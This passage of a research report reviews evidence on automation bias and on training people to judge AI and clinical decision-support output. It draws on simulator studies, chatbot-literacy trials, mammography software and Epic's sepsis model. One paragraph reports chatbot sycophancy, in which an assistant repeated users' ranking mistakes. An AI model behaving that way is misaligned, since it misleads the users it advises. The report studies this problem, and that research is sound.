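Three faults later, the aid missed another one. This time 22% of the group without failures in training overlooked it, about the same as the other group's 18%. They had apparently learned from one real failure on the job what the other group had learned in training, where mistakes did no damage. People can only learn on the job from faults they eventually discover, so a shop that never finds out its fee schedule is outdated won't learn from the error.

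For the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Trainees who had learned that the aid could miss a fault apparently didn't conclude that it could also misidentify one. Lee and See call this specificity, which is usually a good trait but limits what a single exercise can teach. Bahner and colleagues concluded that training should include failures of every function that people will rely on.

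The groups were small, but the 2012 study by Manzey and colleagues tested 88 participants, all of whom had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, a shorter report of the same experiment, reports that the researchers warned all of them to cross-check every diagnosis. Half then received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the main session. When the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 people followed it (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had received only the warning (20.4%).

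The benefit looks less certain when the results are split by how long people worked before the wrong diagnosis. After five correct diagnoses, none of the 22 people with an early failure followed the wrong one, compared with six of the 22 without. After 20 correct diagnoses, which took about two hours, the figures were two and three. These numbers are too small to show that the benefit fades, but most of it came from people tested within half an hour. Still, people in the two-hour sessions who had met an early failure checked more thoroughly throughout, looking at 97% of the necessary readings, against 92% for the others. A course designer would want to know what happens after two months, but none of these experiments lasted that long.

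Parasuraman and Manzey wrote in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The later experiment shows that experiencing a failure can reduce commission errors more than a warning alone. Two people who experienced an early failure still followed the wrong diagnosis, so the result is consistent with the 2010 claim if "prevent" means "eliminate".

### From students in simulators to people at work

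Most of these participants were students, but the bias also affects professionals. The PSQH patient-safety article *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites 2012 and 2014 reviews of health-related studies by Goddard and colleagues. Clinicians abandoned their own correct decisions in favour of wrong advice from technology 6% to 11% of the time. Wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26% in relative terms, so if clinicians would otherwise get 20% of cases wrong, the figure would rise to about 25%. The 26% increase can't be compared directly with the flight results, because the incorrect decisions include mistakes that clinicians would have made without advice.

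Ordinary experience doesn't reliably reduce automation bias. PSQH, citing the 2012 review, reports conflicting evidence that people who gain experience and confidence in their own decisions may rely less on technology, but that familiarity with a system can also make them less alert and lead them to doubt their own instincts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a recent review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that even very experienced radiologists became much less accurate when they received wrong suggestions. Encouraging people to use a chatbot every day therefore won't necessarily teach them to judge it, because their experiences with a reliable product are mostly positive and make checking seem unnecessary.

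Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*, studied an aid for avoiding drone collisions. They note that missed alarms and false alarms had different effects in earlier work, but that the reason is unclear. People may notice one kind of error more easily, or the two kinds may affect trust differently. Course designers need to know which, because learners can't learn much from a failure they don't notice.

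How far results from alarms and diagnostic aids apply to chatbots is also uncertain. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but the studies it identified had not tested this directly. In the Berlin simulation, the warning light stayed red when a participant ordered the wrong repair, whereas a chatbot user who accepts a false statement usually gets no such signal.

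### What a course should stage, and what it costs the seller

The evidence supports teaching people how to check the output first, then exposing them to an unannounced failure of each kind that matters in their work, and afterwards telling them what they missed. Checking has to come first because the Berlin participants had already practised diagnosing faults without the aid. A beginner who sees a chatbot invent a tax rule may become more cautious but still not know where to find the real one.

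A course on reading contracts would therefore need at least one summary with a false statement and another with an important omission. It could also include a quotation that doesn't appear in the source. The Berlin results suggest that learners who practise only on invented facts may keep trusting summaries to be complete. A slide listing all three failures would take much less time, but participants who had only heard about failures did worse in both the 2008 experiment on missed alarms and the 2012 experiment.

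Each of these exercises requires a vendor to make its own product look bad. In the 2012 experiment, one early failure sharply reduced people's trust in the aid, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Someone who asks a chatbot three serious questions a week would need almost seven weeks to see 20 good answers, and a customer on a one-month free trial might cancel before then.

The longer-term result is better for the vendor, because people slowly regained trust while they kept checking. But they were paid participants in a laboratory and could not switch to a competitor's aid. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many customers a vendor would lose by staging a failure, and a sales team may be reluctant to test this.

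A vendor could protect its reputation by showing failures from an older model or an unnamed chatbot. Learners would probably still pick up some useful ideas about what to look for. However, trainees in Berlin didn't extend their doubts about one function of an aid to another of its functions, so learners might easily decide that a different product's mistakes have nothing to do with the one they use.

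Vendors can also fairly object that staged failures exaggerate how often a good product goes wrong. The aid in Bahner's study missed two of ten faults in training, and a chatbot that failed that often in a one-hour course would seem much worse than it is. But one failure was enough to change behaviour in the 2012 experiment. A course could place one failure of each kind among many good answers, then tell learners how often such failures really happen. The vendor would then have to publish its error rates for those tasks.

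## Trials of training for users of AI chatbots

In 2023, just before a difficult task, a group of management consultants had a lesson that showed them a real AI failure and cautioned them against relying on AI too heavily. Such a lesson would answer some of the criticisms of vendors' courses, but the consultants made more mistakes than colleagues who used the same chatbot with no training. Later trials with students, doctors and the general public suggest some reasons, although few measured both the wrong answers people accepted and the right ones they rejected.

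### Trained consultants who made more mistakes

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that Boston Consulting Group (BCG) ran on 758 of its own consultants, with help from academics. About half of them developed ideas for a new shoe and wrote launch plans and marketing copy, work that suited OpenAI's GPT-4. The others advised a fictional company on which of its three brands to invest in, using notes from interviews with insiders and a spreadsheet of financial results. The spreadsheet looked sufficient, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers made the problem hard enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong.

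For each task, the researchers randomly assigned the consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training. The consultants' performance counted towards their annual bonuses.

| | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Brand task: right answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
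| Brand task: coherence of the argument out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Training slightly improved work on the shoe task but cut the share of right answers on the brand task by about 11 percentage points. Training that promotes adoption would produce the same pattern. The brand task can't measure under-reliance, because it was designed so that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong, which left people no right answer to reject.

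Yet the trainers had told the consultants on the brand task about the pitfalls of using GPT-4 for problem solving, shown them an example of its reasoning going wrong and cautioned them against relying on it heavily. The consultants then practised with GPT-4 on a task they had just completed without it. They were also capable of solving the brand problem themselves, since 84% of the group without GPT-4 did so.

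Candelon and colleagues conjecture that training may have made people overconfident in their own ability to use GPT-4, but they report no measure of that confidence. Several other explanations also fit the results.

The difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be partly due to chance. If training had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 8% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from a 22-point fall in correct answers to a 1-point rise. The experiment therefore gives good reason to doubt that the training helped, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

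The trained consultants also finished almost five minutes sooner than the untrained GPT-4 users. This difference is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.02). The clues were in the interview notes, so people who stopped sooner may have read the notes less carefully. They could have stopped early because they were overconfident, or because they were better at prompting and got a finished-looking answer sooner.

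Better prompts may also have made GPT-4's mistakes more persuasive, since a consultant who has learned to ask for a well-structured argument may get one for the wrong brand. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the trained group's recommendations slightly more coherent, although this difference could also be due to chance. Many participants told the researchers informally that they had found GPT-4's reasons very convincing.

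Half an hour of lessons on using GPT-4 suggests that the employer wants people to use it. The rest of a lesson can weaken any caution it includes. If GPT-4 did well in the practice exercise, people may have found the caution less believable.

Researchers could separate some of these explanations by asking people, before they submit an answer, how sure they are of it and how well they think they can use the tool. They could also record which interview notes people open. If trained people were no more confident than untrained people but read fewer of the notes, the lesson would need to change how people work more than how confident they are. The existing results already show that warning people and showing them an example of failure didn't get them to spend longer on the problem.

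### Reading about a chatbot's limits

The consultants' lesson mixed prompting advice with warnings. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a simpler kind of training with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. Nineteen, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and risks, and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of errors. The other 17 read only a short general introduction. The longer text took students 4.3 minutes on average.

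Everyone then worked on eight maths puzzles. ChatGPT had solved four correctly and four incorrectly, and students saw its solution beside each puzzle before deciding whether to use it. Overall, they accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The two groups differed more on the right ones:

| | Short introduction | Text on limits |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
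| Discrimination | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

Only the difference on right answers was statistically significant. On average, the text reduced students' reliance on right answers more than their reliance on wrong ones. It also seems to have made students worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier, because d′, which measures that ability, fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. With so few students, though, this drop could be due to chance.

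A general aversion to ChatGPT remains a reasonable explanation for Puppart and Aru's result. They doubt it because aversion should have reduced acceptance of wrong answers too. But that acceptance did fall, by 7 points, and a sample of 36 is compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The researchers also excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the text about limits, so the group given that text may have had more diligent readers than the other group.

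Students also needed to be able to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. They rejected ChatGPT's wrong solutions 69 times but then chose the right answer only 22 times, so their fallback accuracy, h in the earlier formula, was about 0.32 on these puzzles.

Earlier experiments with short texts had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one by Chiang and Yin in which a warning that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. They also cite a five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a chatbot differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier studies. Chiang and Yin's warning also told people when to be suspicious, which a general list of a chatbot's flaws may not do.

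### Standing notices and fuller warnings

A one-line warning beside a chat window seems unlikely to do much if a four-minute text can leave people no better at judging answers. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three fictional patients and then saw feedback labelled as ChatGPT's that argued for a different diagnosis. A randomly chosen half also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

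Students switched to the other diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. This matches the flight simulations, in which the word "Verify" had no detectable effect. But the students took little of ChatGPT's advice even without the notice, so the notice couldn't have lowered acceptance much. Kıyak and colleagues also made every case ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so the results don't show whether students who switched were relying on ChatGPT too much. A notice might have more effect on people who accept most of what a chatbot tells them.

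In an experiment on health information, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports that longer warnings with structured information about risks lowered people's trust in chatbots but didn't make them more confident overall about when to rely on them. People who scored higher on an objective test of AI literacy became more confident in their decisions, while those who scored lower lost more trust and didn't become more confident.

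This result is discouraging for anyone who plans to open an introductory course with a list of dangers, because beginners are the people most likely to take such a course. But participants' preferences between a chatbot and a search engine shifted only for medical questions and not for emotional companionship, so they didn't turn against chatbots for everything. The experiment measured trust, confidence and preferences, not whether people would have caught a wrong answer.

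### Practice in questioning answers

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in a French middle school that gave pupils, most of them aged 13 to 15, two hours of instruction in how chatbots produce text and why they go wrong. The class discussed common problems in chatbot answers. Small groups then worked through exercises, each with a goal and a ready-made prompt. They predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and, if necessary, rewrote the prompt or asked a follow-up question.

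Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The researchers had secretly left important information out of half the prompts, so that the chatbot would probably give a generic or incomplete answer.

| | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompts accepted | 79.2% | 74.4% |
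| Poor prompts accepted | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

Workshop pupils accepted fewer poor prompts than the others did, but the small difference on good prompts could be chance. Their judgements of whether the chatbot's answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good or poor, which Clerc and colleagues interpret as better judgement. Workshop pupils accepted good prompts 22.9 points more often than poor ones, compared with 12.5 points for the others. However, the average d′ per pupil, 0.53 for workshop pupils and 0.28 for the others, was not reliably different. The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on doubts they already had, for instance by asking another question.

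That is encouraging, since noticing a problem is of little use to someone who then submits the answer anyway. But the researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable instead of assigning pupils at random, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If pupils who miss school at the end of the year tend to be weaker, leaving them out would have raised the workshop group's average, and the control group had no equivalent session to miss.

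The test also covered only part of what chatbot users need. Most of the bad answers came from prompts that lacked information, and pupils could often fix them by asking a better question, which would not fix an invented court case. Clerc and colleagues deliberately did not test checking facts against outside sources or deciding not to use AI.

Training in prompting can also improve results by changing what the chatbot produces. In *The Hidden Cost Of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user's beliefs. Sixty people did survival ranking tasks alone, then discussed their rankings with an AI assistant before making a final decision. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the assistant tended to repeat their mistakes.

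The participants then had training in prompting, either general or focused on sycophancy, and did another task. This time the assistant copied fewer of their errors and gave better advice, although it still copied some. In the earlier formula, such training raises p, the share of the AI's answers that are right, but doesn't necessarily improve a or b, the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. Vendors have good reason to teach this skill, since it makes the product work better.

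### Teaching people when not to ask

In a randomised trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues at the Sydney Health Literacy Lab tried to make people think before asking ChatGPT a question. The participants were 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images on the same topic, and a third saw neither.

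Participants then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions. For higher-risk questions, the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 without a lesson, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The lessons had no detectable effect on ratings for lower-risk questions. General suspicion of ChatGPT would probably have lowered ratings for both kinds of question, so participants seem to have learned to distinguish higher-risk questions from lower-risk ones.

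Ayre and colleagues measured intentions, and someone worried about chest pain at night may not act as they said they would in a survey. The trial also doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have answered the higher-risk questions badly. If its answers were good and the person had no doctor to ask, avoiding it could do harm. But a mistake on a serious question can do more harm, so some extra caution can be sensible even if the chatbot is just as accurate on these questions as on lower-risk ones.

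This is the clearest evidence from these trials that brief lessons can make people more selective about using a chatbot. The lessons were short enough to fit into a vendor's onboarding.

### Doctors with 20 hours of training

A longer course might work better than half an hour of instruction or a four-minute text. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The training was at least five times as long as Anthropic's AI Fluency course.

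Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations along with ordinary reference sources. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations shown to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group received erroneous recommendations in only half of their cases, so if the errors affected scores on those cases alone, the average loss on each was about 28 points.

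Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show how the course affected them. The result shows that doctors can remain vulnerable to a chatbot's errors after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation.

The 14-point drop also combines two effects, because a doctor who gets a wrong recommendation may follow it and also misses the help a correct one would have given. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't separate the two. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians got 70.8% of their cases right alone and 82.6% with a language model, a gain of about 12 points. If ChatGPT helped the doctors in Pakistan as much, losing that help on half of their cases would account for about 6 of the 14 points. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests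 that misleading advice need not explain the whole drop.

The trial with 46 physicians also bears on the common advice to ask a chatbot for its sources. The physicians judged whether each source that the model cited supported its answer. The researchers then looked at cases where the physician's first answer differed from the model's:

| | No supporting source | At least one supporting source |
|---|---|---|
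| Switched to the model's right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Switched to the model's wrong answer | 8% | 65% |

The overall rates imply that physicians found a supporting source for about 70% of the right answers in this comparison and 48% of the wrong ones, so finding a source was useful but limited evidence that an answer was right. Once they had found one, physicians accepted wrong answers almost as readily as right ones. The researchers didn't assign sources at random, and a physician who already liked an answer may have been more willing to see support for it.

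A course that tells people to open the source therefore gives good but incomplete advice. Learners also need practice judging whether the source supports the chatbot's claim and applies to their own case. For a lease, that could mean finding the clause the chatbot cites and then checking whether another clause overrides it.

### Practice, AI literacy and overconfidence

People might also learn a chatbot's limits by using it on difficult work. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues expected this when they ran a second experiment at BCG in spring 2024, reported in *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*. They randomly assigned consultants to use ChatGPT or to rely on Google and websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Each group got 15 to 20 minutes of training in its own tools. Participants then attempted two of three data science tasks, which took up to 90 minutes each, and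 487 people finished both.

ChatGPT users scored higher by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. The researchers had designed the tasks so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone.

Before and after this work, all participants estimated how likely GPT-4 was to solve various problems. The two groups started with similar opinions. Afterwards, the ChatGPT group rated GPT-4's chances 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the other group did on each of the four problems it couldn't solve, such as finding the best move in noughts and crosses. On two of the three problems it could solve, the groups were equally optimistic. Several hours of using ChatGPT had therefore mostly raised people's expectations of GPT-4 on problems it couldn't solve.

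The experiment can't show how much the training contributed, because the same people got both the training and ChatGPT. People who had just written working code for the first time may have given ChatGPT too much of the credit, with or without the lesson. The finding is also about faith in the tool, whereas Candelon and colleagues speculated about people's faith in their own skill with it. Even participants who had overestimated GPT-4 before the experiment gained a lot from using it, though slightly less than the others.

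Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes a study in which about 500 people, half of them using ChatGPT, answered logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. People did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, even though the researchers had promised extra money for accurate estimates. Those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more. Most people prompted ChatGPT only once per question.

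This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that AI courses cause overconfidence. People who think highly of their own abilities may rate both their AI skills and their answers too generously. Still, the correlation is a reason for employers not to assume that a confident, self-described AI expert will review AI output reliably.

Familiarity may carry a similar risk. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how people search for information with chatbots. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, people who trusted chatbots more or knew them better were less likely to end up with the right answer, though trust helped when the chatbot was right. General digital literacy helped people recover from a wrong answer, so experience finding information elsewhere may protect people better than experience with chatbots.

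Other evidence suggests the opposite. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with more background knowledge of AI were less prone to both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite research by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment in line with the AI's recommendation as those who said they were extremely familiar with it. Knowing how AI works, using chatbots often and feeling skilled with them are different things, so studies that use "AI literacy" for all three can seem to contradict each other.

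Questionnaire results add to the confusion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 compared with 51.4), but they didn't rate themselves reliably better at recognising persuasion attempts by AI. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and their own thinking predicted neither how they handled the chatbot nor their final scores.

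### What the more successful lessons contained

The four trials that compared groups with different training, and looked at both good and bad uses of a chatbot, differed in what they asked learners to do:

| | What learners did | Wrong, poor or risky uses | Right, good or safer uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candelon and colleagues | Learned to prompt, saw a failure, heard a caution, practised using GPT-4 | Fewer right answers on the brand task | Slightly better work on the shoe task |
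| Puppart and Aru | Read about how ChatGPT works and fails | No reliable change | Rejected more right answers |
| Clerc and colleagues | Predicted, judged and repaired chatbot answers | Accepted fewer poor prompts | No reliable change |
| Ayre and colleagues | Watched or viewed a short lesson on asking health questions | Less intention to ask higher-risk questions | No detectable change |

In the two more successful trials, learners could apply the lesson directly to a decision. The French pupils practised judging a prompt and an answer, then did the same with new material. The Australians learned about asking ChatGPT health questions, then said which ones they would ask. The Estonian students, by contrast, read that ChatGPT makes mistakes but had to work out for themselves which of its eight solutions contained one.

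The consultants' experience shows that practice alone isn't enough. They had practised using GPT-4 on a problem, but they later needed to find a detail in the interviews that contradicted its answer. A better exercise might have given them a persuasive recommendation for the wrong brand and asked them to find the interview that ruled it out. None of these trials tested the full sequence that the simulator experiments support, in which trainees learn how to check, encounter a failure without warning and then find out what they missed.

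This comparison is tentative because the successful trials also used easier measures, the choice of a prompt and a stated intention, while the trials where training failed required people to catch a wrong answer. The French workshop might also have failed with the Estonian puzzles. The trials used older models, and today's models would probably solve many of those puzzles, so a new trial would need errors that current models still make.

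No published trial appears to have compared a vendor's course with an independent one, so there is no direct evidence on whether vendors' courses teach people to judge AI output better or worse than other courses do. Researchers and employers produced the training in all four trials in the table, and two of the four lessons failed. Even well-intentioned independent training can evidently leave people no better at judging AI, or make them worse at it.

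A trial could settle this by randomly assigning people to a vendor's course, an independent course or no course, then testing them on answers with planted errors and retesting them later. If the vendor's course did worse, researchers would still need to find out whether it left out useful lessons or taught them badly.

OpenAI has already taken part in a randomised trial that included training. One of its employees was among Wiles's co-authors, and its economic research team helped design the tasks.

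## Clinical decision support and what hospitals learned

Hospitals have for decades used clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores or recommendations about a patient. Because hospitals also record what happens to each patient, researchers can work out how often the advice was wrong, which is much harder to do for a chatbot in an office.

### From the vendor to the bedside

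Suppose a hospital buys software that warns of sepsis, a response to infection that damages the organs. Managers choose it partly on the vendor's accuracy figures. Technicians connect it to the patient records and decide how high a risk score must be to trigger an alert. The vendor's trainers, or hospital staff the vendor has trained, then show doctors and nurses how to use it. The alerts start on the go-live date, usually with extra support staff on hand, and after a few weeks they are part of ordinary work.

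Information about a tool's errors can get lost at each step from testing to daily use. The vendor may have measured accuracy at hospitals with different patients, and the buyer may never repeat the test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them locally. A trainer with half an hour will probably spend it explaining which buttons to press, and one who learned the software from the vendor may know only the vendor's error rates. Once the tool is in use, a nurse who dismisses an alert may finish the shift before anyone knows whether the patient had sepsis.

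Epic Systems, which makes the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues studied, advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores vary too much. At the four health systems in the study, this exclusion covered between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. Staff need to know about it, because a nurse who doesn't could take the lack of an alert as a good sign.

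Decision support can disappoint because the product is weak, the claims about it are wrong, or the training is poor. These causes are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. Better training can't make a weak model predict well, although it could teach staff how weak the model is.

### Software that marked mammograms

Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides whether each needs another look. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and early tests were promising. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old cases, including 31 that had first been read as normal, though cancer appeared before the next screening. With the software, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%.

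The radiologists also recalled 23.9% of the cases without cancer, up from 16.9%. The software had mainly made them more willing to call women back. Their ability to tell cancers from healthy scans, measured by calculating d′ from these figures, barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51.

Supporters of the software hoped for a 20% gain in the share of cancers found. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, calculated that with such a gain, for every 1,000 women, the software would reveal about one cancer that the radiologist had missed and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the rest.

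Hospitals adopted the software quickly anyway. In 2001, radiologists used it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, led the first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in ordinary practice. It covered more than 222,000 women at 43 facilities between 1998 and 2002, according to AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*. Seven of the facilities adopted the software during that time. Lehman and colleagues later examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009.

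| | Fenton: before software | Fenton: after software | Lehman: without software | Lehman: with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists flagged | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Healthy women whom they cleared | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In Fenton's study, the biopsy rate rose by about 20% after facilities began using the software, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. The small rise in the share of cancers flagged could be due to chance, since the facilities using the software had only 156 cases. Lehman and colleagues had far more data and found no benefit on any measure of accuracy. They estimated that the United States was spending over $400 million a year on the software.

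Other studies found more benefit from computer-aided detection. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that the radiologist Matthew Gromet found the software helped a single reader catch more cancers with only a small increase in recalls. Lehman and colleagues list his study among those that used historical controls, so other changes over time could have contributed to the result. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* cites a review in which one radiologist with the software found as many cancers as two without it. The software might therefore be useful as a replacement for a second reader, even if it adds little to a single reader's work.

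This case mainly shows a weak product. The early claims were also too optimistic, because they were based on selected cases in a laboratory, whereas in clinics about one woman in 200 has cancer. Poor training could have contributed, but neither large study recorded how radiologists had learned to use the software. When Lehman and colleagues excluded each radiologist's first year with it, the results stayed the same, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. They suggested that proper training might help, but they didn't test any.

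The software was also much cruder than current AI. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, says that AI can now match human readers on many tasks, with especially good evidence in breast screening. The mammography studies are therefore poor evidence about today's products. But they show that a profession can come to use a tool in three-quarters of its work before anyone establishes that it helps.

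### An accuracy figure that depended on the definition

Epic supplies record-keeping software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that scores a patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 76% to 83%. The AUROC is the chance that a patient who develops sepsis will score higher than one who doesn't, so guessing would give 50%.

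In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others tested Epic's sepsis model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 63%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the difference. Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician responded to it, for instance by ordering antibiotics, so the model partly predicted what clinicians already knew. The Michigan team left out scores from patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had stepped in, because a warning is of little use by then.

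The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. Singh said Epic's analysis used a different definition but wasn't wrong.

So Michigan had a weak product, and a claim that was accurate as Epic measured it but misleading to a hospital that wanted early warnings. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of this first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. The Michigan study didn't examine training, but a conscientious trainer who repeated Epic's figure there would have taught nurses to trust the model too much.

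In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. Epic told researchers in a video call that its tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. This time the results supported Epic's claim, and the second version was clearly better than the first. Yet in August 2025 more than 100 health care organisations still used the first version, while 95 used the second.

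A nurse can't tell from an AUROC, even an accurate one, how much to believe an alert, because that depends on the hospital and on the exact question being asked. At Oregon Health & Science University, 26% of the patients whom the new model flagged had sepsis at some point during their stay, but only 2% of the individual scores above the alert threshold came within four hours of sepsis onset. A trainer could truthfully quote either number, but the two would leave very different impressions of how reliable the alerts are.

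Hospitals also need different thresholds. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. No single error rate in a national Epic course would be right for every ward, so each hospital would have to measure its own and give it to the trainers.

### Alerts that staff have reason to ignore

The opposite failure is under-reliance, and Michigan's results for the new model show how it can happen. About 41 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. A threshold that catches 60% of them flags 25, along with 163 patients who don't have it. A nurse who ignored every alert would be right 87% of the time and might see no harm for weeks, but the hospital would lose 25 early warnings for every 1,000 patients.

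The model recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, so the workload depends on how often alerts repeat. Assuming each alert takes five minutes to respond to, staff at Michigan spend about 38 minutes for each case they find if each flagged patient triggers only one alert. If every high score triggers an alert, they need to respond to about 35 alerts to find one case that starts within 12 hours, which takes almost three hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts for this reason, although they point out that this doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate.

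Radiologists had a similar experience with mammography software. Lehman and colleagues cite a large reader study that found its marks had no influence, good or bad, on radiologists' decisions. They also cite a study in which radiologists were less likely to flag some visible abnormalities if the software hadn't marked them. People may learn to dismiss marks but still be reassured by their absence. This may have happened in Lehman's own data, where the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software flagged 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, though the researchers advised caution about this subgroup result.

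Urging nurses to take every alert seriously would make them respond to more false alerts as well as more real ones. It would be more useful to teach them that an alert is a reason to examine the patient, that most alerts are false, and that four in ten real cases trigger no alert. Wong and colleagues suggest that a bedside check by a nurse or a short team meeting could separate real cases from false alerts.

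### An alert that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software that doctors used to keep patient records. It supported itself through drug advertising instead of software sales, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020). In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. Covington's *Electronic Health Record Company Settles Department of Justice Kickback Probe* (2020) describes the case as the first federal criminal action against an electronic health record company.

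The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* reports that Practice Fusion admitted asking an opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. Practice Fusion promised the company a good return on investment from the extra prescriptions. The company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

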